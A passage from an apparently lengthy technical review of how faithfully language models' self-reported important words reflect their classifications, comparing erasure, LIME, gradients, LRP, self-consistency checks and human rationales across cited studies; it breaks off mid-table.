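where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the share that unit $j$ has already received. If a unit with a share of 8 got 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs receive 6 and 2. The total stays at 8, and if the same holds in every layer, the word scores add up to the label's score. Erasure has no such property. The influences in the table above add up to 0.66, which is not the probability of anything.

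Contributions can also be negative. With contributions of 3 and −1, the same rule assigns shares of 12 and −4. The shares grow without limit as the contributions get closer to cancelling out, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

Arras and colleagues explain the difference between LRP and gradients with a picture of a car. The gradient shows which changes would make the picture more or less like a car, whereas LRP shows what in the picture makes it a car. In their experiments on newsgroup posts, LRP was better than the gradient at finding the relevant words.

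LRP needs the weights and a rule for every type of layer in the network, and it takes about as much computation as one backward pass. The rules are hard to define for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because their attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input. Achtibat et al. divide the share equally between the two factors of such a product. You et al. show that the result then depends on how the calculation is programmed, using the example $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the computer multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero would lower the answer by 24, so erasure gives all three the same importance.

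You and colleagues also tested two versions of LRP on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. A version that ignores how the model computed the attention weights agreed better with erasure than the version by Achtibat and colleagues, although theirs does better on other tests of faithfulness. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions for transformers also ignore how the model represents word order, so the shares no longer sum to the right total. Because "LRP" can refer to several different calculations, a claim based on it should identify the version.

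### Measured importance and reported importance

A computed attribution measures the model, so it cannot be made up, though it may answer the user's question poorly. If removing "hate" lowers the probability of "Negative" from 0.96 to 0.41, the word's erasure score is 0.55, even if people find that surprising. Gradients and LRP scores are likewise computed from the numbers in the run that produced the label.

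An attribution-style explanation is also text that the model generates. The model writes "hate" in a second run, on an input that now includes a question, and nothing in this process compares the sentence with and without the word. Doi and colleagues describe the style as simulating feature attribution methods. The answer may reflect how people usually justify such labels more than the processing that led to this label. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest this as one reason the prompted lists in their study did worse than gradient-based scores on faithfulness tests.

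The practical differences begin with access and cost:

| Method | Source of the answer | Minimum access | Cost for $m$ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Change in the label's probability when one word is missing | Label probabilities | $m+1$ runs |
| LIME | Linear fit to outputs on texts with random words missing | Labels | Hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Gradient-based scores | Slope of the label's score at each token's vector | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
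| LRP | Label's score, divided layer by layer | Weights and a rule for each type of layer | About one backward pass after the forward pass |
| Attribution-style explanation | Text the model writes when asked | Text output | One reply |

Erasure can work with labels alone, but it then shows only whether removing each word changes the label, so most words score zero. A user of a closed commercial model usually has to choose between asking the model to list the important words and paying for the many requests that erasure needs. Asking for a list has a much smaller advantage with an open model, because computing a gradient may take less time than generating the list.

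Erasure, gradients and LRP give every word or token a number, so a developer can see that "hate" had seven times the influence of "early" in the worked example. To get a short list, the developer has to choose a cutoff. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the developer also has to combine their scores, and adding them can give a different top word from taking the largest. A list written by the model needs neither step, but it doesn't show how far apart the first and second words were in influence.

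Besides the text, the model's input includes the request "What is the sentiment of the text?", the names of the labels and any system message, all of which can affect the label. Gradients and LRP automatically assign scores to these instructions too, but most programs drop those scores before displaying the rest. The usual request for a list covers only the words of the text, so the answer can't show that the instructions mattered more. Fayyaz and colleagues tested three open models on three tasks before fine-tuning them. In five of the nine combinations, masking every word of the text changed fewer than 2% of the labels, because the models strongly favoured one label. Any list of important words from those texts would therefore have been misleading, even if the words seemed relevant.

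**Repeatability.** With the same model, prompt and settings, erasure, gradients and LRP should return the same scores each time, apart from small numerical differences. LIME's scores can vary because it removes words at random, but using more altered copies of the text reduces the variation. A word list written by the model can change if the output is sampled or if someone rewords the request. Fayyaz and colleagues present this sensitivity to wording as a weakness of prompting that computed methods do not share. Computed methods don't need a request for an explanation, but rewording the classification prompt can still change their scores.

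A false list from a model tends to look reasonable, as "excellent" did for the Dana Marsh review. Computed scores can look strange both when they are correct, as "Posting" did, and when they are noise. A developer who keeps only the results that make sense will lose the main benefit of computing them. It is better to test a strange word by changing it in several texts and checking whether the label's probability shifts.

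### When computed methods disagree

Methods for computing word importance often disagree, which makes it hard to check a model's word list against a computed one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement about which features mattered. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had met the problem in their daily work, and they seemed to have no principled way of resolving it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings) between methods that are widely treated as interchangeable.

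Much of this disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different things. In the sentence with "hate" and "detest", erasure gave each verb 0.04 and the simplified version of LIME gave each 0.29. Both numbers are correct, because erasure measures the effect of removing one verb while the other remains, and the simplified LIME averages that effect over cases with and without the other verb.

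The choice of what counts as a missing word has a similar effect. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a feature can matter relative to one baseline value and be irrelevant relative to another. For text, the baseline might be a marker, a deleted word or a vector of zeros, none of which is the natural opposite of a word like "hate".

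Comparing a word list with erasure scores does not prove whether the list is faithful. Huang and colleagues found that erasure, LIME and ChatGPT's own scores all differed from one another, and none was clearly the most faithful.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output, at the same level of detail and with the same treatment of missing features. For a text classifier, this means using the same prompt and label, and removing words and combining tokens into words in the same way. If one program explains the probability of "Negative" and another explains the difference between the scores for "Negative" and "Positive", their rankings can differ even if both programs work correctly. It is more worrying when a single method's ranking changes between runs with identical settings. If this happens with LIME, the first thing to try is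 using more altered copies of the text.

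## Testing whether the listed words mattered

Any list of important words, whether a model or an algorithm produced it, can be tested by removing the listed words from the text and having the model classify what remains. This test showed that the list for the Dana Marsh review was false.

### The self-consistency check

The self-consistency check turns this test into a fixed procedure:

1. Have the model classify the text, and record the label.
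2. Ask the model for the words that support the label.
3. Replace every listed word in the text with "[REDACTED]".
4. Open a new session and have the model classify the edited text, using the same prompt as in step 1.
5. Compare the two labels.

A program repeats this for many texts, and the share of explanations that pass is the faithfulness score. The check adds only one classification per explanation. It needs neither the model's weights nor its probabilities, so it also works with a closed commercial model. Researchers had used the same idea before Madsen and colleagues, removing the words that an external algorithm ranked highly and measuring how much the model's numerical output changed.

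Step 4 needs a new session because the old one still contains the original text, the first label and the list. With "hate" still in the context, the model may answer "Negative" again. It may also change its answer because the edit suggests that the user wants a different one. Madsen and colleagues worry about this second effect, which is strongest for counterfactuals, where the user has just asked for a text with the opposite label.

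The prompt has to stay the same in both classifications, because changing it can change the label by itself. Madsen and colleagues tell the model both times that the paragraph may contain words marked "[REDACTED]", even though the original never does. They tested one model without this notice, and its accuracy hardly changed.

They use a marker because deleting words can leave ungrammatical text or create a new claim. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good", so the model would be classifying a sentence that praises the film, when the developer wanted to know how it would classify the original with one word missing. The marker at least shows that something is missing. Huang and colleagues deleted words because that was the usual practice, but they cite earlier work in which the way of removing words favoured some evaluations over others. Two faithfulness scores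 are therefore hard to compare if one researcher used a marker and the other deleted the words.

### What counts as a pass

Doi and colleagues pass an explanation if the label changes. Madsen and colleagues let the model answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", and call a list faithful if the model can no longer classify the text without the listed words.

The two rules can give different results for the same list. In "I [REDACTED] waking up early.", the missing word could be "hate" or "love". If the model is allowed to answer "unknown", it can do so, and "hate" passes the test. If it has to choose between "Positive" and "Negative", it may still guess "Negative", because people complain about early mornings more often than they praise them. "Hate" then fails, even though the model had relied on it.

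A forced choice also makes the score depend on which label the model defaults to when the text contains little evidence. Suppose a model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.7 for a text made up entirely of markers. A list that supports "Negative" will then have trouble passing however good it is, while a list that supports "Positive" may pass after a few words are removed. A developer can check for this by having the model classify such a text and by reporting the faithfulness score separately for each label.

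Allowing "unknown" avoids the guess, but it can make the test too easy to pass. The prompt mentions redaction and offers "unknown" as an answer, so the model may choose it whenever it sees a marker. In one of Madsen's examples, Llama2-70B answered "unknown" partly because, it said, there were several blank spaces where important information might have been. That reason would apply to almost any text with blanks in it. To find out how much of the score comes from the markers alone, a developer can replace the same number of randomly chosen words with markers and count how often the model answers "unknown".

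Anyone who copies Madsen's rule also has to decide in advance how to count some borderline answers. If the label changes from "negative" to "positive", the model can still classify the text, so the list seems to fail. But Madsen and colleagues also say the model should no longer be able to make the same prediction, and a reversed label would satisfy that. "Neutral" is just as unclear, because it can mean that the text has a balanced tone or that nothing in it helps the model decide.

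### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flip

A yes-or-no check of whether the label changes discards a lot of information. If blanking a word lowers the probability of "Negative" from 0.96 to 0.55, the word fails the check, just like a word that has no effect. If the model's probabilities are available, a developer can measure the size of the change.

Let $\hat{y}$ be the label the model gave to the text $x$, and let $S$ be the set of listed words. Write $x_{-S}$ for the text without the listed words and $x_S$ for the text with only the listed words left. Three common measures are then

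$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-S})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{S})$$

$$\text{decision flip} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x_{-S}) \neq \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

High comprehensiveness means that removing the listed words eliminated much of the model's support for the label. For sufficiency, a low value is good because it means that the listed words alone support the label almost as strongly as the whole text does. Decision flip is the self-consistency check with Doi's pass rule.

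The following table applies them to "I hate waking up early.", which the model labelled "Negative" with a probability of 0.96. The numbers are invented, and those for the text without the listed word come from the erasure example.

| Listed word | Probability of "Negative" without the word | Probability with only the word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Decision flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
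| hate | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 1 |
| early | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0 |

"Hate" does better on all three. If both calculations remove words in the same way, the comprehensiveness of a one-word list equals that word's erasure score, so the word with the highest erasure score always has the highest comprehensiveness.

Huang and colleagues adapted these measures to short lists. They also used two others that need a full ranking of the words. One is the fraction of words a program has to remove, in order of importance, before the label changes. The other is how well the ranking matches the effect of removing each word.

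A faithfulness score can depend heavily on the model being explained. Huang and colleagues found that removing the word an explanation ranked highest changed ChatGPT's label for only 7% to 18% of sentences, whether the ranking came from ChatGPT itself or from a computed method. For a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, the label changed for about 25%. They think ChatGPT could often infer the missing words, or that it treated the gaps as small typing errors, as a person would. A low faithfulness score can therefore come from a classifier that copes well with damaged text.

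Their decision flip rule treats a review as positive only if ChatGPT's number is above 0.5, but ChatGPT tended to write exactly 0.50 once a sentence had lost most of its words. A score of 0.50 counts as a changed label if the review was positive before and as unchanged if it was negative. Madsen and colleagues introduced "unknown" partly to avoid such problems.

### Early results from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy

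Madsen and colleagues applied the check to five open chat models from 2023: Llama 2 (70 and 7 billion parameters), Falcon (40 and 7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI updates them often, so nobody could repeat the experiment on the same version. They also feared legal liability under the licence if they reported unfaithful explanations.

They used the test portions of four datasets:

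| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 25,000 |
| bAbI-1 | Where a person is, after one or more simple sentences about people moving around | 1,000 |
| MCTest | The answer to a multiple-choice question about a story | 600 |
| RTE | Whether a statement follows from a paragraph | 277 |

Llama2-70B's word lists were faithful only on bAbI-1 and RTE. Mistral's were far better than every other model's on film reviews, although it was one of the smallest models. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Falcon did very poorly. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends heavily on the model, the task and the style of explanation. On film reviews, for instance, Llama 2 was most faithful when it wrote counterfactuals, Mistral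 when it listed words and Falcon-40B when it redacted the text.

The good results on bAbI-1 are less impressive than they seem. Given the text "Mary went back to the office. Then, John went back to the bathroom.", a person needs only "Mary" and "office" to say where Mary is. Llama2-70B listed "back" and "office". It answered "unknown" when both words were blanked out, so the list passed the test, even though "back" probably contributed nothing.

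In one example, a reviewer called a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and also complained that this Australian story seemed to take place in America and that its hero had an Irish accent. Llama2-70B labelled the review "Negative" and listed "awful" and "worst" as the words supporting that label. The list failed the test because the model still answered "Negative" with both words blanked out.

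The list was wrong as an answer to Madsen's request for necessary words, but "awful" and "worst" may still have influenced the label. The complaints about the setting and the accent remained in the text and may have been enough for the label. The model may also have inferred that the missing words were negative. Blanking the complaints as well would help to separate these possibilities. When Llama2-70B had to redact the same review itself, it removed "America", "Irish" and part of the hero's name but left "awful" and "worst" in place, and that explanation also failed.

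Madsen and colleagues tried six versions of the request for words on Llama2-70B. They asked what the sentiment was, what "you" would call it or what "a human" would call it, and marked the gaps with either "[REDACTED]" or "[REMOVED]". The Ned Kelly list was the same and failed all six times, and the overall scores changed little. They note that a better prompt might still exist, so a failure is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a success. But they consider even one natural prompt that produces unfaithful lists a serious problem, because ordinary users cannot tell which prompts work. This is a fair warning to users, though it does not show that the model is unable to explain itself.

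The comparison between models needs more caution. Each model's score covers only the texts it classified correctly, and accuracy varied a lot, so the models' scores cover different texts. Madsen and colleagues also set no limit on how many words a model could list. Mistral may have been better at finding the words that mattered in film reviews, but listing more words or answering "unknown" more readily would also have raised its score. They ran each prompt once, with settings that left little randomness. All five models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

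### When a good list fails

The self-consistency check can reject a good answer if several words support the same label. Suppose a model labels "A terrible, boring film" as "Negative" and gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| Words blanked out | Probability of "Negative" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.97 | Negative |
| A | 0.97 | Negative |
| terrible | 0.86 | Negative |
| boring | 0.91 | Negative |
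| film | 0.96 | Negative |
| terrible, boring | 0.38 | Positive |

A list of both adjectives would pass, but if the model may list only one word, it fails on this text whichever word it picks, even if it can predict its own behaviour perfectly. "Terrible" gets the same result as "A", although "terrible" influences the label more than any other word and "A" doesn't influence it at all.

The problem is common in ordinary writing because people who dislike a film usually say so more than once. It is also one reason a low score in the one-word setting is hard to interpret. In Doi's data, even the words that erasure picked passed only about a third of the time. A faithfulness score of 0.30 would be poor if the best possible score were 1, but good if it were 0.35.

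Comprehensiveness works better on this example. It is 0.11 for "terrible", 0.06 for "boring", 0.01 for "film" and 0 for "A", so it ranks the four answers sensibly even though none of them changes the label. If only labels are available, a developer can allow longer lists, or try every pair of words when no single word changes the label. The number of pairs grows quickly with length, from six in a four-word text to 4,950 in a 100-word text.

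Failures of this kind also depend on the model's initial confidence. If the probability of "Negative" starts at 0.52, blanking a nearly irrelevant word could lower it to 0.49 and change the label. That word would pass the test, even though "terrible" fails after lowering the probability by 0.11. Average scores therefore tend to be higher on texts that the model classifies with low confidence, even if its explanations of them are no better.

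### When a poor list passes

A very long list can pass the test because redacting its words leaves hardly any text to classify. Madsen and colleagues concede that redacting the entire paragraph would count as faithful under their definition. They consider such an explanation useless to people but treat usefulness as a separate matter, and say they did not see this happen in practice.

Less extreme lists can still be more likely to pass because of their length. One RTE paragraph reported that Microsoft was raising the storage limit of its Hotmail service to 250MB, after similar moves by rivals, and the model had to decide whether a statement about that increase followed from the paragraph. Llama2-70B answered "yes" and listed eight entries, including "Hotmail" and "250MB" but also "Google", "Yahoo" and "Lycos". The list passed with no penalty for the competitors' names, which have no bearing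 on whether Hotmail raised its limit.

The same example shows that blanking some other listed words was also unnecessary for a pass. When Llama2-70B redacted the paragraph itself, it left in "Microsoft" and "storage capacity", and the model still answered "unknown". A developer can find unnecessary words by restoring the listed words one at a time. If the list still passes with a word restored, blanking the others was enough.

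For this reason, Doi and colleagues compare explanations only when they contain the same number of words. They note that a model could otherwise get an unfairly high score by listing too many. In their tests on short social-media posts, a 7-billion-parameter model without extra training scored 0.120 when it had to list exactly one word and 0.216 when it could choose how many to list. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.234. Some of this gain may be deserved, since some labels do depend on several words, but some probably comes from removing more text, and the totals don't show how much comes from each.

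Holding the length fixed makes comparisons between models fairer, and comparing the listed words with random words shows how good a given score is. A 40% pass rate for three-word lists is weak evidence that the model can identify the words that mattered if three random words from the same texts pass 35% of the time, but much better evidence if they pass 5% of the time. The random words should be similar in kind to the listed ones, because words like "the" and "of" would rarely pass and would make the listed words look better than they are.

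### Blanked text is unusual text

The markers that can distort erasure scores can distort the self-consistency check in the same way.

Madsen and colleagues offer some evidence that the markers did little harm. With word lists, a program inserts the markers, but with redactions the model writes them itself, so the redacted text should be closer to what the model would normally produce. The two styles gave similar results, and nearly identical ones for Llama2-70B across the different prompts. Their conclusion that the markers cause no problem is too strong, because the model has to classify a text full of markers in both cases, and any unusual effect of the markers would change both scores in the same way.

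Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that tests of this type are unsuitable for self-explanations from language models. Their argument draws on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many evaluations of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar predictions for similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

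They think language models violate all three. A model can give different answers to the same input. A trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change a prediction, so a label that changes when a word is blanked does not necessarily mean the word was important. The model can also ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, so it may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing one is removed. It may refuse to answer if the text is unnatural.

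A developer can measure most of these problems. Classifying the unedited text several times shows how much the label varies by chance. If the label changes in 4% of those runs, a faithfulness score of 5% is almost no evidence that the listed words mattered. Harmless edits, such as removing a comma or blanking an unimportant word, give a similar baseline for sensitivity to small changes.

The assumption of independence also harms the self-consistency check less than it harms methods that score words one at a time, because the check blanks out all the listed words together and so allows them to depend on one another. The check still goes wrong when words outside the list can support the same prediction in their place, as in the Ned Kelly review.

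Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if a model keeps its label without the listed words, that is some evidence against its list. They also argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their position paper reports no new experiments and offers no replacement for the tests it criticises. It makes a good case for repeated runs and controls, but a weaker one for giving up on blanking words.

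### Consistency and faithfulness

Another objection would apply even if blanked text caused no problems. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests that compare a model's outputs measure whether those outputs are consistent. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, which these tests don't examine. A model could classify texts by one process and write explanations by an unrelated one, and still pass if its explanations usually listed the words its classifications depended on.

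For example, the label for "I hate waking up early" could depend on "hate", while the model lists that word only because people usually would. Madsen and colleagues would still accept this list as faithful, which fits their point about models that imitate people well, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank would call it only consistent.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP to compare more directly how a model uses its input when it predicts and when it explains. It uses SHAP, which scores each part of the input by its average effect on the output as different combinations of the other parts are present or missing. CC-SHAP computes one set of scores for the model's prediction and another for its written explanation, then measures how well the two agree. Each text gets a score from −1 to 1 instead of a pass or a fail, and the measure works for explanations written before or after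 the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank used it on 100 examples from each of several tasks. They report that models can pass the usual tests because their outputs look consistent, while CC-SHAP shows that they use the input very differently when they predict and when they explain.

Most of the values were small. In one set of results for step-by-step explanations, the averages ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, and Parcalabescu and Frank marked anything at or above 0.10 as high.

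It is also unclear whether a faithful word list should score well on this measure. To name the most important word in a sentence, a model may have to rule out all the others, even if only that word affected the label. The two sets of scores would then differ even though the list was correct. SHAP also works by leaving out parts of the input, so CC-SHAP does not fully avoid the problem of unusual text. Its advantage over the self-consistency check is that it examines how the model produced the explanation.

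How damaging the objection is depends on the kind of claim in the explanation. If a model writes that it weighed the praise against the complaints and found the complaints more serious, blanking words cannot confirm that it did. Under Madsen's definition, an attribution-style explanation means only that the listed words are necessary for the model's prediction, which is a claim about behaviour. If "hate" passes the test, the label did depend on having that word in the text, at least compared with having a marker there, however the model came to list it.

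A pass is weaker evidence about the next list. A model that lists the words people would choose will do well on a test set if its classifications there depend on those same words, but it will fail on texts like the Dana Marsh review. A developer who wants to know whether the lists can reveal such errors should therefore include texts likely to produce them, such as reviews in which the critic's name and the praise point to opposite labels, and report the faithfulness score for those texts separately.

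## How listed words compare with computed importance and human choices

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret next to the scores of other explanations. Researchers have therefore compared the words that models list with the words that erasure, LIME, gradients or LRP ranked highly, and with the words that people marked.

The results of these studies seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's own word scores were about as faithful as LIME's. Fayyaz and colleagues found prompted lists less faithful than gradient-based scores. Brandl and Eberle (2024) found nearly the opposite in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. That paper is a retitled 2026 revision of their study of film reviews and forced labour, and it uses newer models and adds a third task. Much of the conflict comes from how the studies set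 up their comparisons.

### What a fair comparison needs

All the methods have to explain the same classifier, with the same weights and the same prompt. Huang and colleagues could meet this condition for word scores but not for short lists, because asking for a list changed the prompt. They ignored this difference and treated each list as if an outside program had written it.

The word lists being compared also have to explain the same label. Human annotators usually mark words that support the correct label, but a model sometimes predicts a different one. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore asked for words supporting the correct label when they compared lists with human choices, and for words supporting the predicted label when they tested faithfulness.

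The number of listed words affects both comparisons, because masking more words changes more labels and a longer list covers more of what people marked. Fayyaz and colleagues told the model how many words people had marked in each text and asked for that many. On short biographies, this raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's lists and human choices to 50%, from 33% when the model chose the length. They could enforce only a maximum, though. If a model listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, the program masked fewer words for that model than for a gradient method.

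These comparisons also need a baseline of random words. Fayyaz and colleagues drew random words from the same texts, in the same numbers. For the comparison with people, they repeated the draw 100 times. Huang and colleagues had no such baseline, which limits what their results can show.

Faithfulness and agreement with people also need separate scores, since a list can have either without the other.

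### Agreement with words that people marked

Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words that the model and the annotators either both select or both leave out, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a review has 20 words, a person marks five, the model lists five, and three of them match. They agree on those three words and on the 13 that neither selected, so $p_o$ is 16/20, or 0.80. The chance agreement $p_e$ is $0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.625$. Kappa is therefore $(0.80 - 0.625)/(1 - 0.625)$, or about 0.47, on a scale where random lists average 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

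They tested Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The range in the table covers all four models.

| What the model had to decide | Average length in tokens | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive or negative | 21 | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Whether an article shows physical or sexual violence against workers | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
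| Whether it shows excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Whether it shows abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Whether it shows abuse of vulnerable people | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Whether Wikipedia statements support a claim about the climate | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The film reviews included Danish and Italian translations. Agreement on these was usually similar to the English figures, but it fell to 0.31 for Mistral in Italian, 0.32 for Mistral in Danish and 0.33 for Gemma in Danish. All the models still classified the translated reviews well, so a model can label text correctly in a language even when its word list is a poor match for the words native speakers would mark.

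Brandl and Eberle added the climate task in the revision. They selected 104 claims, each with five statements retrieved automatically from Wikipedia, and three annotators marked the words that supported or contradicted the claim. Many claim-statement pairs were hard to judge. For example, one claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or region given, and one of the retrieved statements mentioned bears but not polar bears. The annotators' agreement with one another averaged only 0.36, which makes Gemma's 0.24 look much less poor than it would against a maximum of 1.

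Each model's figure covers only the texts it classified correctly, so the figures for different models come from different texts. This probably explains why Gemma had some of the highest agreement on the forced-labour articles although it was often among the worst at classifying them. Its macro-F1 (a score averaged over the two labels, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.25 for abuse of vulnerable people. Brandl and Eberle asked for words only where an article did contain the abuse and the model had answered "yes". A model that answers "yes" too readily meets both conditions easily on articles that contain the abuse, and its mistakes on the other articles don't lower its agreement.

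Fayyaz and colleagues used three other tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MedicalBios, it picks one of five medical occupations for the subject of a biography. They used F1 to measure overlap, which combines precision (the share of listed words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the model listed). The scores below are percentages for models without extra training.

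| Words chosen by | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, when asked | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |
| Input×Gradient, computed on Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, when asked | 46.1 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, when asked | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |

On FEVER, the word lists from Llama-3 and the other two open models overlapped with human choices less than random words did. If people mark a third of the words, a random draw of the same size will get about a third of them right, so doing worse takes a systematic difference. For the claim that the Lincoln-Douglas debates happened in Alton, Illinois, people marked "Alton", "on", "October" and "15" in the evidence, while Mistral listed "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates". Part of the mismatch is trivial, because human annotators mark whole phrases, including words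 like "on", and models mostly list content words. But Mistral also left out "Alton", which is what the claim was about, and seems to have listed the topic of the passage instead of the evidence.

Llama-3 made a similar error on e-SNLI. In one sentence five children were playing soccer, and in the other there were ten. People marked "Five" and "ten", but Llama-3 listed "children" and "playing", which appear in both sentences and are unrelated to the contradiction.

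Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that computed scores match human choices better than prompted lists in most cases. Before fine-tuning, a computed method matched human choices best in five of the nine combinations of open model and task, and a prompted list did in the other four, including all three on MedicalBios. After they fine-tuned the models to classify more accurately, computed methods led in seven of the nine. For Llama-2 on e-SNLI, the overlap between Input×Gradient and human choices rose from 35.4 to 46.4, almost in step with the model's accuracy. With the same kind of training, the overlap between Llama-3's prompted lists and human choices fell from 43.1 to 30.0.

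This result has two possible explanations. The models may have learned to rely on the words that people rely on, as the gradients suggest, without their lists reflecting the change. That would be evidence that the lists don't track the classifier. Alternatively, training a model to output only labels may damage its ability to answer other requests, including a request for important words. Fayyaz and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation, in which explaining works separately from classifying. Fine-tuning on a mixture of labels and unrelated instructions would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

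Larger models don't necessarily choose the words that people choose either. Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) classify 300 Persian texts by emotion and list the five most influential words in each. Twenty-five native speakers did the same. On average, pairs of models shared more than half of their words. Models and people shared fewer, even though the comparison covered only texts they had labeled the same way. People tended to pick colloquial and emotional words, while the models picked emotionally neutral words that were central to the meaning.

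Mehrazar and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that the models have converged on statistical shortcuts while people draw on culture and context. In the first stage, only one person annotated each text, so the study did not measure how often two people would have chosen the same five words. People can differ a lot in what they mark, as the film-review annotations of 2007 showed. If two Persian speakers would also have shared fewer than half of their words, the models' disagreement with people would need no special explanation.

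### When every method gets the same score

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores with erasure and LIME on 100 film-review sentences. With the label first, the results were as follows.

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label changes without the top word | Share of words removed before the label changes (lower is better) |
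|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |
| Erasure | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |

No method was best on every measure, whether the model gave its importance scores before or after its prediction. Yet the three methods ranked the words very differently. Huang and colleagues found this surprising because, for earlier classifiers, explanations that disagreed also tended to differ in quality.

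One explanation is that the tests could not separate good rankings from bad ones. Because ChatGPT's stated confidence was coarse, erasure left about 15 of the 18 words in an average sentence tied at zero when the scores came first. Huang and colleagues ordered tied words randomly, so most of the erasure ranking was noise, and so were the effects the tests were meant to measure.

A fifth measure, not in the table, checks whether a method's word scores match the change in ChatGPT's confidence when each word is removed. Erasure scores are that change, so erasure should have scored close to 1, but it scored 0.00 with the scores first and −0.02 with the label first. Similar results on this measure therefore cannot show that two methods are equally good.

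The sample was also small. The gap between 7% and 14% in the table is seven sentences.

Huang and colleagues also mention the possibility that all three methods are mediocre and that a much better explanation exists, which none of them produced. A third possibility, which they do not discuss, is that quite different rankings can be about equally good when several words support the same label, as in "A terrible, boring film". Methods can therefore disagree and still score similarly, though in this experiment the weakness of the tests is probably the larger factor.

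The tests should work better when they remove several words at once, because a bigger edit is more likely to change ChatGPT's confidence. Huang and colleagues tested short lists this way, removing about a fifth of the words. When ChatGPT gave the label before the words, the label changed for 31% of sentences using ChatGPT's list, 31% using LIME's top words, 29% using the words ChatGPT had scored highest, and 17% using erasure. When it gave the words first, the label changed for 40% using LIME and 34% using ChatGPT's list. LIME also had the highest comprehensiveness in both cases, at 0.17 and 0.18, against 0.10 and 0.11 for the list. ChatGPT's list had the best sufficiency, so its words supported the label slightly better on their own.

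Huang and colleagues conclude that a model's own scores could be a faster substitute for LIME. That is reasonable advice for someone who can't spend 20 minutes on requests for each sentence. But without a comparison to randomly chosen words, we can't tell whether 31% is a good result for either method.

### Listed words against gradients

Fayyaz and colleagues measured how often masking the chosen words changed the label, and found larger differences between methods. Unlike Madsen and colleagues, they kept the texts that the model had misclassified, which made up more than half of some datasets.

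Keeping them showed the problem described earlier, that some models favoured one label so strongly that masking changed almost nothing. On e-SNLI, the open models were right on 31% to 38% of texts before fine-tuning, about as often as if they had guessed among the three labels. Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" (that the second sentence follows from the first) for more than 80% of the texts. Of the three tasks, only MedicalBios gives a usable comparison for models that haven't been fine-tuned, because all of them got at least 83% of the biographies right.

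| Words masked in MedicalBios, before fine-tuning | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.5% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
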